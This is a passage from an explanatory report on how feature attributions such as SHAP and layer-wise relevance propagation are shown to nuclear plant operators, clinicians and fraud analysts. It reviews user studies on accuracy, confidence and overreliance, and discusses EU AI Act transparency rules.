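The comparison with aspirin is weakest when conditions change. Suppose the plant starts to run hotter and installs a thermometer with a wider range, which now normally reads 1.7 on the old scale. Even with no pressure drop, f gives a score of 6 × (0 + 1.7 − 1) = 4.2 and recommends the leak procedure for a healthy plant. A network that capped each reading at 1 before adding them would give a score of 0. The two networks agree whenever the readings are between 0 and 1, so nobody could have told from the plant's earlier records which one would fail.

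Medicine has the same problem. A trial in people with healthy kidneys does not establish a safe dose for a patient with failing kidneys. A doctor who knows that the kidneys remove the drug can foresee that it may build up. Similarly, an engineer who knew that f adds the two readings could have predicted the false alarm. The one-line rule produces the same error, but anyone who reads it can see that a temperature reading above about 1.67 is enough alone.

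There are other ways to catch this error. An engineer could run the network at 1.7 before the change, or the software could warn that the reading is higher than any in the records. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* also points to research that estimates a model's uncertainty from its internal representations. Such estimates could warn users about likely errors without requiring them to understand the internals. Even the bars would help, because they give temperature all 4.2 points when the quiet plant is the baseline, and an operator who knows that leaks lower the pressure should find that suspicious.

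A missed leak is harder to catch. Suppose the plant starts to carry a fluid that cools the pipe as it escapes. If it leaks, sensor A reads 1, the temperature reading stays at 0, and the score is only 2. A check for unusual inputs would give no warning, because both readings are within their usual range and the records contain the same combination without a leak. If the display shows bars only with a recommendation, the operator won't see any.

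An operator who knew that the network never recommends the procedure without a temperature rise would realise that the lack of a recommendation means little here, and would investigate the pressure drop. They could learn this from f, q or the one-line rule, without knowing what each hidden unit does. With a large network, engineers have to find such blind spots by testing, which covers only some of the possible conditions. A reliable account of the mechanism could reveal blind spots nobody had thought to test for, but current tracing methods are too incomplete to guarantee that.

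## How attributions are shown to operators

An attribution method returns one number for each feature, but operators rarely see the full list. Nobody could take in a list of 391 readings during an alarm. Designers therefore choose a unit, drop most of the features, combine related sensors, and present the result as a picture or a sentence. Each step makes the display easier to read but loses information, even if the attribution is exact.

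### From a list of numbers to a screen

Many networks return a probability, and software can explain either the probability itself or its log-odds, which is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). Suppose the plant's software treats f − 4 as log-odds, so that the threshold score of 4 corresponds to a probability of 50%. With the quiet plant as the baseline, the same leak case has these Shapley values:

| Unit | Quiet plant | Pressure | Temperature | Leak case |
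|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | −4 | +5 | +3 | 4 |
| Probability | 1.8% | +53.3 points | +43.1 points | 98.2% |

Pressure's bar is 67% longer than temperature's in log-odds but only 23% longer in probability. Log-odds are unfamiliar to most people, and an operator can't convert a bar into percentage points without knowing the starting probability. One unit of log-odds raises a probability of 50% to 73%, but a probability of 2% only to about 5%. Probabilities are easier to read but make strong evidence look weak near 0% and 100%. If another reading raised the log-odds from 4 to 8, its bar on the probability scale would be less than 2 percentage points long.

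Showing only the largest bars can leave out most of the score. If five readings contribute 1 point each and the other 386 contribute 0.02 each, the hidden readings add up to about 7.7 points, more than the 5 points shown on the screen. An extra bar for "all other readings" would show this total, although positive and negative contributions could cancel inside it.

Combining the attributions of several sensors hides differences between them. If one thermometer contributes 3 points and another −3, a display that adds them shows 0 for temperature, while one that takes the highest value shows 3. Taking the highest value also favours systems with many sensors, because they have more chances of a high value.

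A bar chart can show the size and direction of each contribution. A heat map or a coloured plant diagram usually shows these less precisely, but it also shows where the readings come from. Showing the location can mislead operators, because a pump marked in red looks broken, when the colour means only that the network used readings from it.

An attribution written as a sentence leaves out the numbers and can easily add a claim about causes. "The score is high because the pressure has dropped and the temperature has risen" fits all three networks that had bars of 5, 3 and 0, although they would respond differently to a faulty thermometer. "The pressure drop caused the alarm" is true of the network's output, but an operator could take it to mean that the pressure drop is the underlying fault in the pipe.

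### A nuclear diagnosis on a plant map

*Concept of understandable diagnostic cause visualization with explainable AI* (Shin, Kang and colleagues, 2025) presents a display for nuclear plant operators that uses most of these steps. When something goes wrong, operators compare alarms and symptoms with the entry conditions in written procedures, and may have to consider hundreds of possible events. The researchers used 425 scenarios from a plant simulator to train a network to recognise normal operation and 15 abnormal events, such as a leaking steam generator tube.

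The network takes 391 parameters from 30 systems or components. Shin and colleagues arranged them as an image of 38 by 50 pixels in which each system has its own region, and repeated some parameters to fill the space. The image has two channels, one for current values and one for changes over the last five seconds. A convolutional network, which looks for patterns in small neighbouring areas, makes the diagnosis. In a test with 315 new scenarios, it was right in 99.98% of cases.

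A comparison network that received the parameters in random order was just as accurate at diagnosis, but its explanations spread relevance over many more components.

To explain a diagnosis, the software uses layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts with the network's output and passes it back one layer at a time. Each unit divides its relevance among the units that feed into it, in proportion to what they contributed:

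Rj = Σi [ aj·wji / (Σk ak·wki + ε) ] · Ri

Here aj is the activity of unit j, wji is the weight of its connection to unit i in the next layer, Ri is the relevance of unit i, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. In the leak case, the combined unit gets 6 of the 8 points and the pressure unit gets 2. Sensor A and temperature contribute equally to the combined unit, so each gets 3 of its points, and the result is again 5, 3 and 0.

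LRP divides the output once instead of averaging over coalitions, so its results are not Shapley values. With the temperature reading at 0.6, they match DeepLIFT's results rather than the Shapley values.

Shin and colleagues use a version of the formula above that counts only positive contributions. Suppose a unit with a relevance of 2 receives 3 from one reading and −1 from another. The original formula assigns them 3 and −1, but the positive-only version assigns 2 and 0. Shin and colleagues want to spare operators conflicting information, but an operator checking a diagnosis needs to see the evidence against it.

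The software rescales the attributions so that the highest is 1 and the lowest is 0. Attributions of 5, 3 and 0 and attributions of 0.5, 0.3 and 0 both become 1, 0.6 and 0, so the operator can no longer tell strong evidence from weak.

### Removing what does not fit the physics

The last step uses multilevel flow modelling, which represents a plant as flows of mass and energy between its parts. For each abnormal event, Shin and colleagues set the matching part of the model too high or too low, and the modelling software traced the paths along which the disturbance could spread. The display software then chooses what to show:

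1. It gives each component the highest relevance score among its parameters.
2. It adds up these scores along each path for the diagnosed event.
3. It keeps the path with the highest total and removes every component outside it.

Adding up scores favours long paths. Five components with scores of 0.2 each would beat a single component with 0.9.

The screen shows the diagnosis and marks the remaining components in red on a plant map, with larger marks for higher relevance. Selecting a component shows trends for its most relevant parameters. The main screen leaves out the relevance scores and the network's prediction values, so operators cannot see how close the second most likely event was.

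In all three of the published case studies, the filter removed one of the three main systems that LRP had identified, and another took its place:

| Event | Main systems according to LRP | Main systems on the operator's screen |
|---|---|---|
| Steam generator tube leak | Essential service water, steam generator, low-pressure feedwater heater | Steam generator, low-pressure feedwater heater, pressurizer |
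| Loss of seal water to a coolant pump | Steam drying and reheating, coolant pump, reactor | Volume control tank, coolant pump, reactor |
| Loss of condenser vacuum | Condensate system, low-pressure feedwater heater, essential service water | Condensate system, low-pressure feedwater heater, circulating water |

Shin and colleagues count these removals as successes. For the loss of condenser vacuum, they accept that essential service water may be relevant to the network's diagnosis, but say that showing it to operators could interfere with their reasoning.

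The filter makes the explanation more plausible but less faithful. Suppose the network recognises a steam generator leak and LRP assigns some of the relevance to readings from the essential service water system. The network may have learned a quirk of the simulator that does not exist in a real plant, it may have found a real symptom that the procedures leave out, or LRP may have assigned the relevance wrongly. An engineer would want to investigate any of these, but the filter hides the unexpected relevance that would prompt an investigation.

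The filter is riskier still when the diagnosis is wrong, because it uses the paths for the event the network diagnosed. If the network mistakes one leak for another, the filter keeps the components that fit the wrong event and removes those that suggest a different one. The operator then sees a physically coherent explanation for a wrong diagnosis. The network's diagnosis was correct in all three case studies, so they do not show how the display behaves after an error.

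Simplifying the map makes sense because the unfiltered version had red areas in systems with no clear connection to the event, which could confuse operators under pressure. A compromise would be to keep the simple map and add a line of text giving the share of total relevance that lay outside the chosen path. If that share were large, the operator would know to check the diagnosis.

In *An Approach to Establishing Operator Trust Through an Explainable Diagnostic Model*, Shin and Lee feed relevance scores to a second classifier, which judges whether the diagnosis is trustworthy. An unusual pattern of scores can then serve as a warning about the diagnosis instead of being left off the display, but the operator has to rely on a second model.

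Shin and colleagues tested whether LRP found parameters that mattered to the network. They replaced up to ten of the highest-ranked parameters with their normal values and measured how much the network's performance fell. On a scale where 10 means no loss, LRP scored 9.38, against 9.60 for Grad-CAM and 9.96 for a gradient map. This is modest evidence that LRP's relevance scores were more faithful than those of the other two methods, but it does not apply to the filtered map.

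No operators tested the display. Shin and colleagues compared its output with the written entry conditions and left a usability evaluation for future work, so their claims about understanding and trust remain untested. An evaluation could test whether the label "diagnostic cause" misleads operators. In the steam generator case, the screen also marks the low-pressure feedwater heater, whose temperature helped the network recognise the leak, and an operator might wrongly conclude that the heater is at fault.

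### Other displays for plant staff

Shin and colleagues also describe earlier work that used SHAP. Park and colleagues' system combined a recurrent neural network with boosted decision trees and showed operators SHAP values as evidence for a diagnosis. Reddy and colleagues used SHAP to show which features made a model uncertain, which helps an operator decide whether to rely on the model.

Cho and Lee (2026), in *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants*, show attributions less prominently, alongside other evidence. Their screen colours plant systems red, orange or yellow for high, medium or low contributions. The colours are quick to read, but two systems with almost equal contributions can get different colours if they fall on either side of a cut-off.

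The same screen lists alternative diagnoses with confidence levels, the time left before the reactor would shut down automatically, and a true-or-false table of the procedure's entry conditions. It also warns of faulty instruments. The entry conditions are especially useful because operators can check them against plant readings without relying on the network's explanation. Cho and Lee have not yet evaluated the design with operators.

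*Explainable Artificial Intelligence Technology for Predictive Maintenance* (Walker, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) describes an interface built at Idaho National Laboratory for staff who monitor cooling-water pumps at nuclear plants. Its diagnoses come from random forests or support vector machines, not neural networks. Users can request an explanation from SHAP or LIME, which fits a simple model to the original model's behaviour around one case. The default chart instead compares several signals over time, because one of the intended users asked for it.

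In one example, the software diagnosed fouling, and the LIME chart ranked the temperature difference across the cooling water first because it was above 14.59 degrees. The report also describes the motor current as within an "acceptable range" of 46.52 to 258.61 amps. LIME normally takes such ranges from the spread of the training data, not from engineering limits, so a current inside the range is not necessarily safe.

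The interface also warns when a case is unlike the training data. Walker and colleagues showed why this matters when they tested models of a pump motor's temperature on cases outside the training range. The random forest's 95% confidence interval contained the true value 43% of the time for the cases closest to the training data, but only 4% of the time for the most distant ones. SHAP bars would not reveal this problem, because they look just as neat when the prediction is wrong.

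The researchers showed a reduced version to people at a nuclear instrumentation conference and received 32 survey responses. Twenty-eight respondents agreed that the explanation chart made them more comfortable with the recommendation. Only 11 said they would be comfortable making decisions without fully understanding the algorithm, and 7 said they would trust it over their own conclusion. The respondents were probably not the intended users, and the survey measured their trust but not their ability to spot a wrong recommendation.

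*Demonstration and Evaluation of Explainable and Trustworthy Predictive Technology for Condition-based Maintenance* (Walker, Lin and colleagues, 2024) presents a later version that adds language models to answer questions and describe the charts. The team cut off the title of one chart to test whether a model would recognise the missing context. The help screen shades generated text by a confidence rating based on an automatic check of its facts. This could help users notice unsupported statements, but if a chart does not faithfully represent the neural network, an accurate description of that chart will not either.

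### How professionals read SHAP charts

Even people who build models misread these charts. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur and colleagues observed 11 data scientists using SHAP and another interpretability tool, and surveyed 197 more. Few could accurately describe what the charts showed, and many trusted the tools too much. Operators usually have less training in these methods, although they know more about the equipment or patients the data describe.

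Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, interviewed 15 German healthcare professionals, including 12 cardiologists and two heart failure nurses. Each professional saw the same patient's risk of worsening heart failure, as predicted by a random forest from seven laboratory values. They compared a SHAP bar chart with a table of counterfactuals and a short rule that used two of the values.

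Twelve of the 15 participants ranked the SHAP chart first, mainly because they could read its bars and colours quickly. But seven participants showed some confusion about what the chart meant, and several found the axis labels and units unclear. One cardiologist said, "I don't know what a SHAP value is". A brief explanation cleared up the confusion, but the researchers had also introduced each format beforehand, so the problem could be worse on a ward where nobody is there to help. Six participants misread the table, taking its separate what-if scenarios for a series of measurements over time.

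Participants also wanted information that SHAP does not provide. One nurse asked for normal ranges, so that the display would show whether a laboratory value was unusual as well as how much it had raised the risk. Some cardiologists wanted trends, because a steep rise can matter more than a single value. The model had learned from individual test results and did not use trends. A display that added a trend line as context for the doctor would therefore need to make clear that the model had not used it.

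Some of the positive comments are also a concern. Nine participants felt that they could learn something about the prediction's accuracy from the SHAP chart. The chart can reveal that a model relies on something odd, but its bars do not measure accuracy. Ten said that the explanation matched their clinical experience, which makes it plausible but does not show that it is faithful to the model. One cardiologist would use it when deciding medication doses, although a feature that raises the predicted risk is not necessarily one that treatment should change.

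Haas and colleagues recommend showing SHAP first, with counterfactuals available on request. This matches the participants' preferences, but the interviews did not test whether participants could interpret a new chart correctly or recognise a wrong prediction.

Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025), in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, also found that SHAP was the favourite among ten clinicians, this time with a boosted-tree model. Two of them thought aloud as they worked, and each spent an average of 17 seconds on a SHAP chart but more than 30 on a decision tree. Speed is useful in an emergency department, but it can mean that clinicians aren't looking closely. The clinicians agreed with 86% of predictions even though half were wrong.

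### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for systems that it classes as high-risk, which include certain safety components in the supply of electricity, gas, heating and water. Three of its articles deal with explanations:

- **Article 13** is for deployers, the organisations that use a system. Providers must make the system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately.
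- **Article 14** is for the people who oversee a system, such as operators, and aims to protect anyone it could harm. It must be possible for overseers to interpret the output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system.
- **Article 86** is for people affected by a decision, such as a refused loan applicant. They can ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. It does not cover critical infrastructure, so it would not apply to decisions based on a power plant's safety system.

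The high-risk duties in Articles 13 and 14 do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment has moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as critical infrastructure and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. Article 86 is in a different chapter, with an original start date of 2 August 2026. Because it covers only high-risk systems, it is unclear how much anyone can rely on it before the other high-risk rules apply.

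None of the three articles requires attributions. Article 14 mentions interpretation tools but does not name a method or require an account of the network's internal steps. Bergomi and colleagues therefore overstate the Act when they write that it will require any AI system in clinical practice to explain its reasoning process to users. A provider could choose a readable model, or combine clear instructions with warnings about unfamiliar cases. A SHAP chart would do little to meet Article 14 if operators misread the bars.

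The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), in its guidance on machine learning, defines explainability as the ability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how an application produces its results, with suitable detail and timing. The guidance is not legally binding, and the definition does not require attributions. The definition is still a useful standard for displays such as the nuclear plant map, because a filter that makes an explanation easier to understand can also make it less reliable.

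## What happened when operators were given attributions

Researchers have given attributions to fraud analysts, doctors and air traffic controllers. Some measured how often people decided correctly, and others measured confidence, workload or willingness to accept the advice. These outcomes often changed independently of each other, so a display that people like may not improve their decisions.

### Separating the explanation from the advice

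An explanation usually comes with a recommendation, which may help on its own. To measure what the explanation adds, a study has to compare people who see both with people who see the same recommendation alone. Comparing people who see both with people who get no advice measures the combined effect.

In *Evaluating the clinical utility of artificial intelligence assistance and its explanation*, Jin and colleagues (2024) asked 35 neurosurgeons to grade brain tumours on 25 scans, first alone, then with a neural network's prediction, and finally with the prediction and a SmoothGrad map. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the prediction and 88.5% with the map as well. The improvement from adding the map was not statistically significant and amounts to one more correct scan for every five surgeons. Of the decisions that surgeons changed because of the map, 31% were wrong.

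*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. It reports that explanations had a positive effect on decisions in 23 of the 34 studies that measured this. The 23 include Jin and colleagues' study because accuracy rose from 82.5% to 88.5%, but most of that rise came from the model's prediction, so the tally overstates how often explanations helped.

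The same problem affects a study that used SHAP in lung cancer. In *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, Prelaj, Miskovic and colleagues (2026) asked 20 physicians, half of them lung cancer specialists, to forecast how patients would respond to immunotherapy. Each physician assessed ten patients, first without advice and then with a model's prediction and SHAP charts. No physician saw the prediction without the charts. The models were a logistic regression and a standard survival model, not neural networks.

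With the advice, the physicians' accuracy in forecasting whether the cancer would be controlled rose from 57% to 65%. They recognised 87% of the patients whose cancer was controlled, up from 72%. But the cancer was controlled in 65 of the 100 patients, so answering "yes" every time would also have been right 65% of the time. The figures imply that the share of patients with progressing cancer whom the physicians recognised fell from about 29% to about 24%. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from saying "yes" more often.

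The physicians also chose one of five ranges for how long each patient would survive. They chose correctly in 16.5% of assessments without advice and 22.5% with it, compared with 20% expected from random guessing. Agreement between specialists and non-specialists on disease control rose from 0.11 without advice to 0.48 with it, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. Both groups had seen the same advice, so a hospital should not treat their closer agreement as that of two independent opinions.

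In an influential early study, *Explainable machine-learning predictions for the prevention of hypoxaemia during surgery* (2018), Lundberg and colleagues found that anaesthetists predicted low blood oxygen better with explained risk estimates from a boosted decision tree model than without them. The result encouraged interest in SHAP for medicine, but it does not show how much the explanations contributed, because the control condition had neither the estimates nor the explanations.

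### Accuracy and confidence

*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested a deep neural network that recommends insulin doses for hospital patients. Four junior and four more experienced clinicians set doses for 40 cases, first without advice, then with the network's dose, and then with the dose and an explanation. The first two rounds served as controls, and at least a week passed between rounds. Three specialists agreed on the reference doses.

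| Study and measure | No advice | Advice | Advice and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues: correct grades | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| He and colleagues: average error in units of insulin | 1.14 | 1.01 | 0.89 |
| He and colleagues: confidence from 1 to 10 | 7.18 | 7.79 | 8.49 |

The average dosing error fell by about the same amount at each step. Neither fall was statistically significant on its own, but the total fall was. All eight clinicians went through the rounds in the same order with the same patients, so practice may explain some of the improvement. Eight clinicians are also too few for a precise estimate of what the explanation added.

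Confidence rose in both groups, but accuracy improved significantly only among the junior clinicians. The experienced clinicians' doses hardly changed. Their added confidence could be harmless if their doses were already good, but it could also make them less likely to ask a colleague about a difficult case.

Fraud and risk analysts show the same split on a larger scale. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 participants, some of them professional fraud analysts. The cases came from a real fraud-detection system and four public datasets on credit, income and maternal health. For each case, the participant saw a model's score, either alone or with a bar chart and short written reasons based on one of eight versions of Shapley values. This comparison isolates the effect of the explanation, but none of the models was a neural network.

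The researchers report their results as odds ratios, which divide the odds of a correct decision with an explanation by the odds without one. The odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. A ratio of 1 means no difference. For accuracy, the ratios ran from 0.76 to 1.19, and none differed reliably from 1.

The study makes a large benefit from explanations unlikely, but a modest benefit or a small loss in accuracy remains possible. The best result, 1.19, has a margin of error from roughly 0.8 to 1.7. If analysts were right 80% of the time without an explanation, that range would correspond to between about 77% and 87% with one.

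The effects on confidence were clearer. Participants rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong. The odds of a higher rating rose by a factor of 1.58 with conditional Shapley values, 1.55 with baselines taken from counterfactual cases, and 1.49 with a baseline of average values. If 40% of ratings were "strong" without an explanation, a factor of 1.55 would raise that to about 51%. Two other versions had almost no effect, with factors of 1.11 for marginal values and 1.02 for a version that fills in absent features with random values from their whole range. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues nevertheless call the increase consistent across explanations.

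Participants rated the version that samples each absent feature's value separately from past cases as the clearest, but other charts increased their confidence more, and this version's effect on confidence was not reliable. They rated the zero baseline as the most confusing, and a typical review took 16% longer with it than with no explanation. A plant that uses a zero baseline because it is quick to compute should check that its operators understand the comparison with zero.

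Technical tests did not predict these reactions. Analysts were less confident with charts that gave most of the credit to a few features, although designers often assume such charts are easier to use. Tests that measure how removing the top-ranked features changes the score did not predict clarity or confidence either. These tests can help an engineer check whether an attribution is faithful, but they cannot replace a trial with the people who will use it.

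### When the advice is wrong

Overreliance means following a recommendation when it is wrong, and operators can become more confident without doing this. To measure overreliance, a study has to include wrong recommendations and report those cases separately. Only six of the 51 studies in Ud Din and colleagues' review directly tested how explanations affected safety. Two found an improvement, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. By contrast, 24 of the 33 studies that measured trust found that explanations increased it.

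In the lung cancer study, Prelaj and colleagues report that physicians followed the model's advice on disease control in 74.5% of cases where it was correct. When it was wrong, specialists followed it 72.2% of the time and non-specialists 63.6%. The specialists barely distinguished between correct and incorrect advice, although they had the most knowledge to check it with. Physicians who could use the SHAP charts to spot mistakes would have followed correct advice much more often than incorrect advice.

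Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested how wrong advice affects clinicians in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They gave 457 clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, along with advice from neural networks that read chest X-rays. Clinicians were right 73% of the time without advice. Advice from a deliberately biased network reduced their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. With added heat maps, which could have revealed that the network relied on the wrong part of the image, accuracy was still 9.1 points lower than without advice. The 2.2-point difference was not statistically significant.

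In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023) collected 2,760 decisions from 92 radiologists reading mammograms. Heat maps, with or without additional information about the suspicious area, did not make the radiologists less likely to follow incorrect AI suggestions. The researchers designed these explanations by hand instead of generating them from a network, so the study tested how radiologists use such displays and did not evaluate an attribution method.

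One possible reason for these results is that people do not look more closely at explanations when they need to. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) tracked physicians' eyes in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI recommendations* and found that the physicians paid no more attention to the explanations when the advice was unsafe than when it was safe. A heat map cannot help someone catch an error if they have already accepted the advice and only glance at the map.

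More detailed explanations can make the problem worse. In *The impact of AI explanations on clinicians' trust and diagnostic accuracy in breast cancer* (Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak, 2025), 28 clinicians received AI advice on breast cancer with increasingly detailed explanations. As the detail increased, they found the display harder to understand and made less accurate diagnoses than with the advice alone, but their trust in the system did not change significantly.

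The fraud study indirectly suggests the same risk. When the model's error increased by one unit on the study's scale, the odds that an analyst decided correctly fell by 81%, but the odds of a higher confidence rating fell by only 20%. An analyst's confidence was therefore a poor warning that the model had made a mistake. Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable, because a case that misleads a model can also mislead a person.

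Operators can also ignore good advice. Carlile, Hurt and colleagues (2020) put a neural network with heat maps into routine use for COVID-19 chest X-rays and reported the results in *Deployment of artificial intelligence for radiographic diagnosis of COVID-19 pneumonia in the emergency department*. The network was accurate, but the 45 emergency physicians did not change their diagnoses. They could also consider the patient and other tests, whereas doctors in an experiment see little besides the case description and the advice. Experiments may therefore overstate how much advice and explanations influence decisions at work.

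### Acceptance and workload

A hospital that introduces a decision-support system may want doctors to accept its recommendations more often. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) tested this with 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before surgery. Each doctor made decisions on six written cases before and after seeing the system's recommendation, which was shown alone, with SHAP, or with a clinical explanation.

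Doctors accepted the advice most when it came with a clinical explanation. The comparison included the result without an explanation, so the gain can be credited to the explanation. Acceptance was also correlated with trust, satisfaction and ease of use. The findings are good evidence that doctors prefer reasons in familiar medical terms. But greater acceptance improves care only if the advice is right, and a clinical explanation could also increase acceptance of a mistaken recommendation by making it sound sensible.

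The insulin system developed by He and colleagues shows how designers can make an explanation sound more medical without changing the model. Its software estimates the effects of single features and pairs of features using a regression, to which the researchers added medical rules. In one case, a patient's lunchtime insulin had fallen from 6 units to 3 and their blood glucose after lunch had risen from 11.7 to 14.8 mmol/L. The software originally reported that this combination lowered the recommended dose. A new rule changed the reported effect to an increase, as a doctor would expect.

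The rules made specialists more likely to approve of the explanations. The share of items they judged correct in every respect rose from 52.5% to 74.3%. But the network still calculated the dose the same way. If it really had lowered the dose in response to that combination, the corrected explanation hid a fault that a doctor would want to know about.

The researchers also tested whether clinicians noticed the content of the explanations. For ten cases, they shuffled the features and their effects, and asked experts to check that the results made no medical sense. They then showed clinicians these false explanations beside the network's usual dose, without warning them. The system's benefit, measured by a score that combined accuracy and confidence, shrank and sometimes became a loss, especially for junior clinicians.

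So the clinicians did respond to what the explanations contained. The combined score does not show whether their doses got worse or they only became less confident, which would be a sensible reaction to a nonsensical explanation. Because the test changed only the explanations, it also does not show whether a correct explanation would have helped anyone catch a wrong dose.

Air traffic controllers must decide quickly, and extra information can slow them down. In *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2025) tested a display with 11 experts, who had an average of 15 years of operational experience, and 10 students near the end of their training. Participants had to detect aircraft on conflicting courses and resolve the conflict. A program suggested solutions either with a heat map or without an explanation.

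The researchers estimated mental workload from the brain's electrical activity, recorded with scalp sensors. With the heat map, workload was lower, and both students and experts were more willing to use the system. Students expected it to have a larger effect on their work than experts did. The program gave advice in both conditions, so the comparison isolates the effect of the heat map.

The adviser was a genetic algorithm, not a neural network. It generated many sets of flight paths, scored each set by the length of any conflicts, the distance flown and the number of turns, and repeatedly combined and altered the better ones. The study is therefore evidence about how controllers react to a visual explanation, not about methods such as SHAP or integrated gradients.

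Lower workload is useful in a control room, but the map may lower it either by helping controllers understand the suggestion with less effort or by reassuring them so that they check it less. Brain activity alone cannot distinguish these two causes. A follow-up study could include some unsafe suggestions and measure how many of them controllers reject with and without the map.

### How much an explanation could add

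An explanation can improve decisions only if there is room for improvement. *Explanations are a Means to an End* provides a way to calculate that room before a trial. It imagines an ideal decision-maker who knows how often each combination of readings goes with each state of the world, and who always chooses the action with the highest expected payoff. For readings X, actions a, states s and a payoff u(a, s), this decision-maker's average result is

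R(X) = E[ maxₐ E[u(a, s) | X] ]

The inner expression is the expected payoff of an action for one set of readings. The decision-maker picks the best action for those readings, and the outer average covers all possible sets of readings. R(∅) is the best average result without readings. The difference, R(X) − R(∅), is the most anyone could gain from using the readings.

Suppose the four combinations of pressure and temperature are equally common in the leak plant, and there is a leak exactly when both readings are high. A correct decision scores 1 and a wrong one 0. Someone who never started the leak procedure would be right 75% of the time, so R(∅) is 0.75. Someone who used the readings could be right every time, so R(X) is 1 and the largest possible gain is 0.25. If operators already decide correctly 90% of the time with the recommendation alone, an explanation can add at most 10 percentage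 points.

The value of better information depends on the payoffs. If leaks occur in only 1% of cases and every mistake counts equally, never starting the procedure is right 99% of the time, and better information seems almost worthless. But if an unnecessary procedure is a loss of 1 and a missed leak is a loss of 100, the average loss per case is 1 for never starting the procedure and 0.99 for always starting it. Perfect use of the readings would avoid any loss, so the information is worth 0.99 per case. A study that reports only accuracy could miss most of what matters to this plant.

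The software calculates the explanation, the bars of 5, 3 and 0, from the readings and the network's output. An ideal decision-maker who has both and can make full use of them therefore learns nothing new about the leak from the bars. Formally, if X is the readings, Ŷ the output and Z the explanation, then R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ).

Real operators may still benefit from explanations, because they cannot make full use of 391 readings during an alarm. An explanation can direct their attention to a reading they would have missed, or give them new information if the screen does not show all the network's inputs. An operator may also have information that the network lacks, such as an unusual noise from a pump, and an explanation could help them see that the network has not used it. Each of these benefits depends on a specific limit on what the operator can see or work out, and a designer should be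 able to say which limit an explanation addresses.

The paper applies its method to a decision about whether to perform a biopsy, using hospital records and chest X-rays. Making full use of the patient's information could improve the average payoff by about 0.12, or a quarter of the payoff without it. When the ideal decision-maker saw only an explanation, SHAP and LIME scores gave it less information about the disease than a similar past case did, and every type of explanation gave it much less than the full patient information.

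These calculations help explain why a meta-analysis cited in the paper found that explanations did not significantly improve decisions made with AI advice. They do not show that any particular display is useless. If people perform well below the ideal even with good advice, they have room to improve, and a trial is needed to find out whether the explanation helps.

### Explanations that an operator can check

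Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation helps when it lets a person verify that the advice is correct. In their account, explanations often fail to improve decisions because most only describe what influenced the model, so the person still has to solve the original problem to check the advice.

The leak bars fail this test because they would be the same if both pressure sensors had failed on a hot day. Suppose the screen instead displayed the prediction that a leak between two valves should make the flow lower at the far end than at the near end. The operator could compare two flow meters in seconds, and the result would be evidence for or against a leak regardless of what the network had computed.

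Studies of prostate scans are consistent with this account. In *Why are explainable AI methods for prostate lesion detection rated poorly by radiologists?* (Gulum, Trombley and colleagues, 2024), ten radiologists assessed attribution maps and found them hard to understand and of no clinical use, mainly because the maps highlighted the wrong places. *Interactive explainable deep learning model informs prostate cancer diagnosis at MRI* (Hamm, Baumgärtner and colleagues, 2023) instead used explanations based on medical concepts. The seven radiologists in that study understood and trusted the explanations and scored the scans more accurately.

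The results may have differed because a radiologist can look at a scan and judge whether a described feature is present, but has to guess what the network responded to in a coloured area. However, the studies were small and used different designs, and neither tested both kinds of explanation on the same radiologists. Ud Din and colleagues conclude that the type of explanation matters at least as much as having one. Their reading of the evidence is reasonable, but a direct comparison is still needed.

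Checking also takes time, and if verifying the advice takes as long as deciding alone, the operator gains little from the system except a second opinion. On this account, explanations are therefore more useful when they point to a quick test. In the insulin study, clinicians could compare some of the explanation with the glucose readings on the patient's chart, which may partly explain why false explanations affected them. The physicians given lung cancer forecasts could make no such comparison, because they could not check what would happen to a patient months later. SHAP charts could show them which blood tests had influenced the forecast, but not whether the forecast was right.

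### Changing how the advice reaches the operator

If attributions alone do not prevent overreliance, designers can change what operators see or when they see it. For example, they can show how uncertain the model is. The fraud study suggests that people pay attention to this. For each one-unit increase in the uncertainty of the model's score, on the study's scale, the odds that analysts gave a higher confidence rating fell by 56%. The model's actual error had a much weaker effect.

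The model's uncertainty had no clear effect on the analysts' accuracy once the researchers controlled for the model's error. People were less confident when the model's uncertainty was high, but it was the model's errors that misled them. Stating uncertainty can therefore protect operators from errors the model makes with low confidence, but not from those it makes with high confidence, which it could even make more persuasive. A warning about unfamiliar cases, like the one in the cooling-pump interface, could catch some of these confident errors.

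Another option is to make operators record their own decision before they see the advice, on the theory that someone who has already examined the case will be less likely to accept a wrong recommendation without thinking. The physicians in the lung cancer study had to make a forecast before they saw the model's, and they still followed wrong advice in about two-thirds of cases or more. We cannot tell whether deciding first reduced that number, because no group saw the advice from the start.

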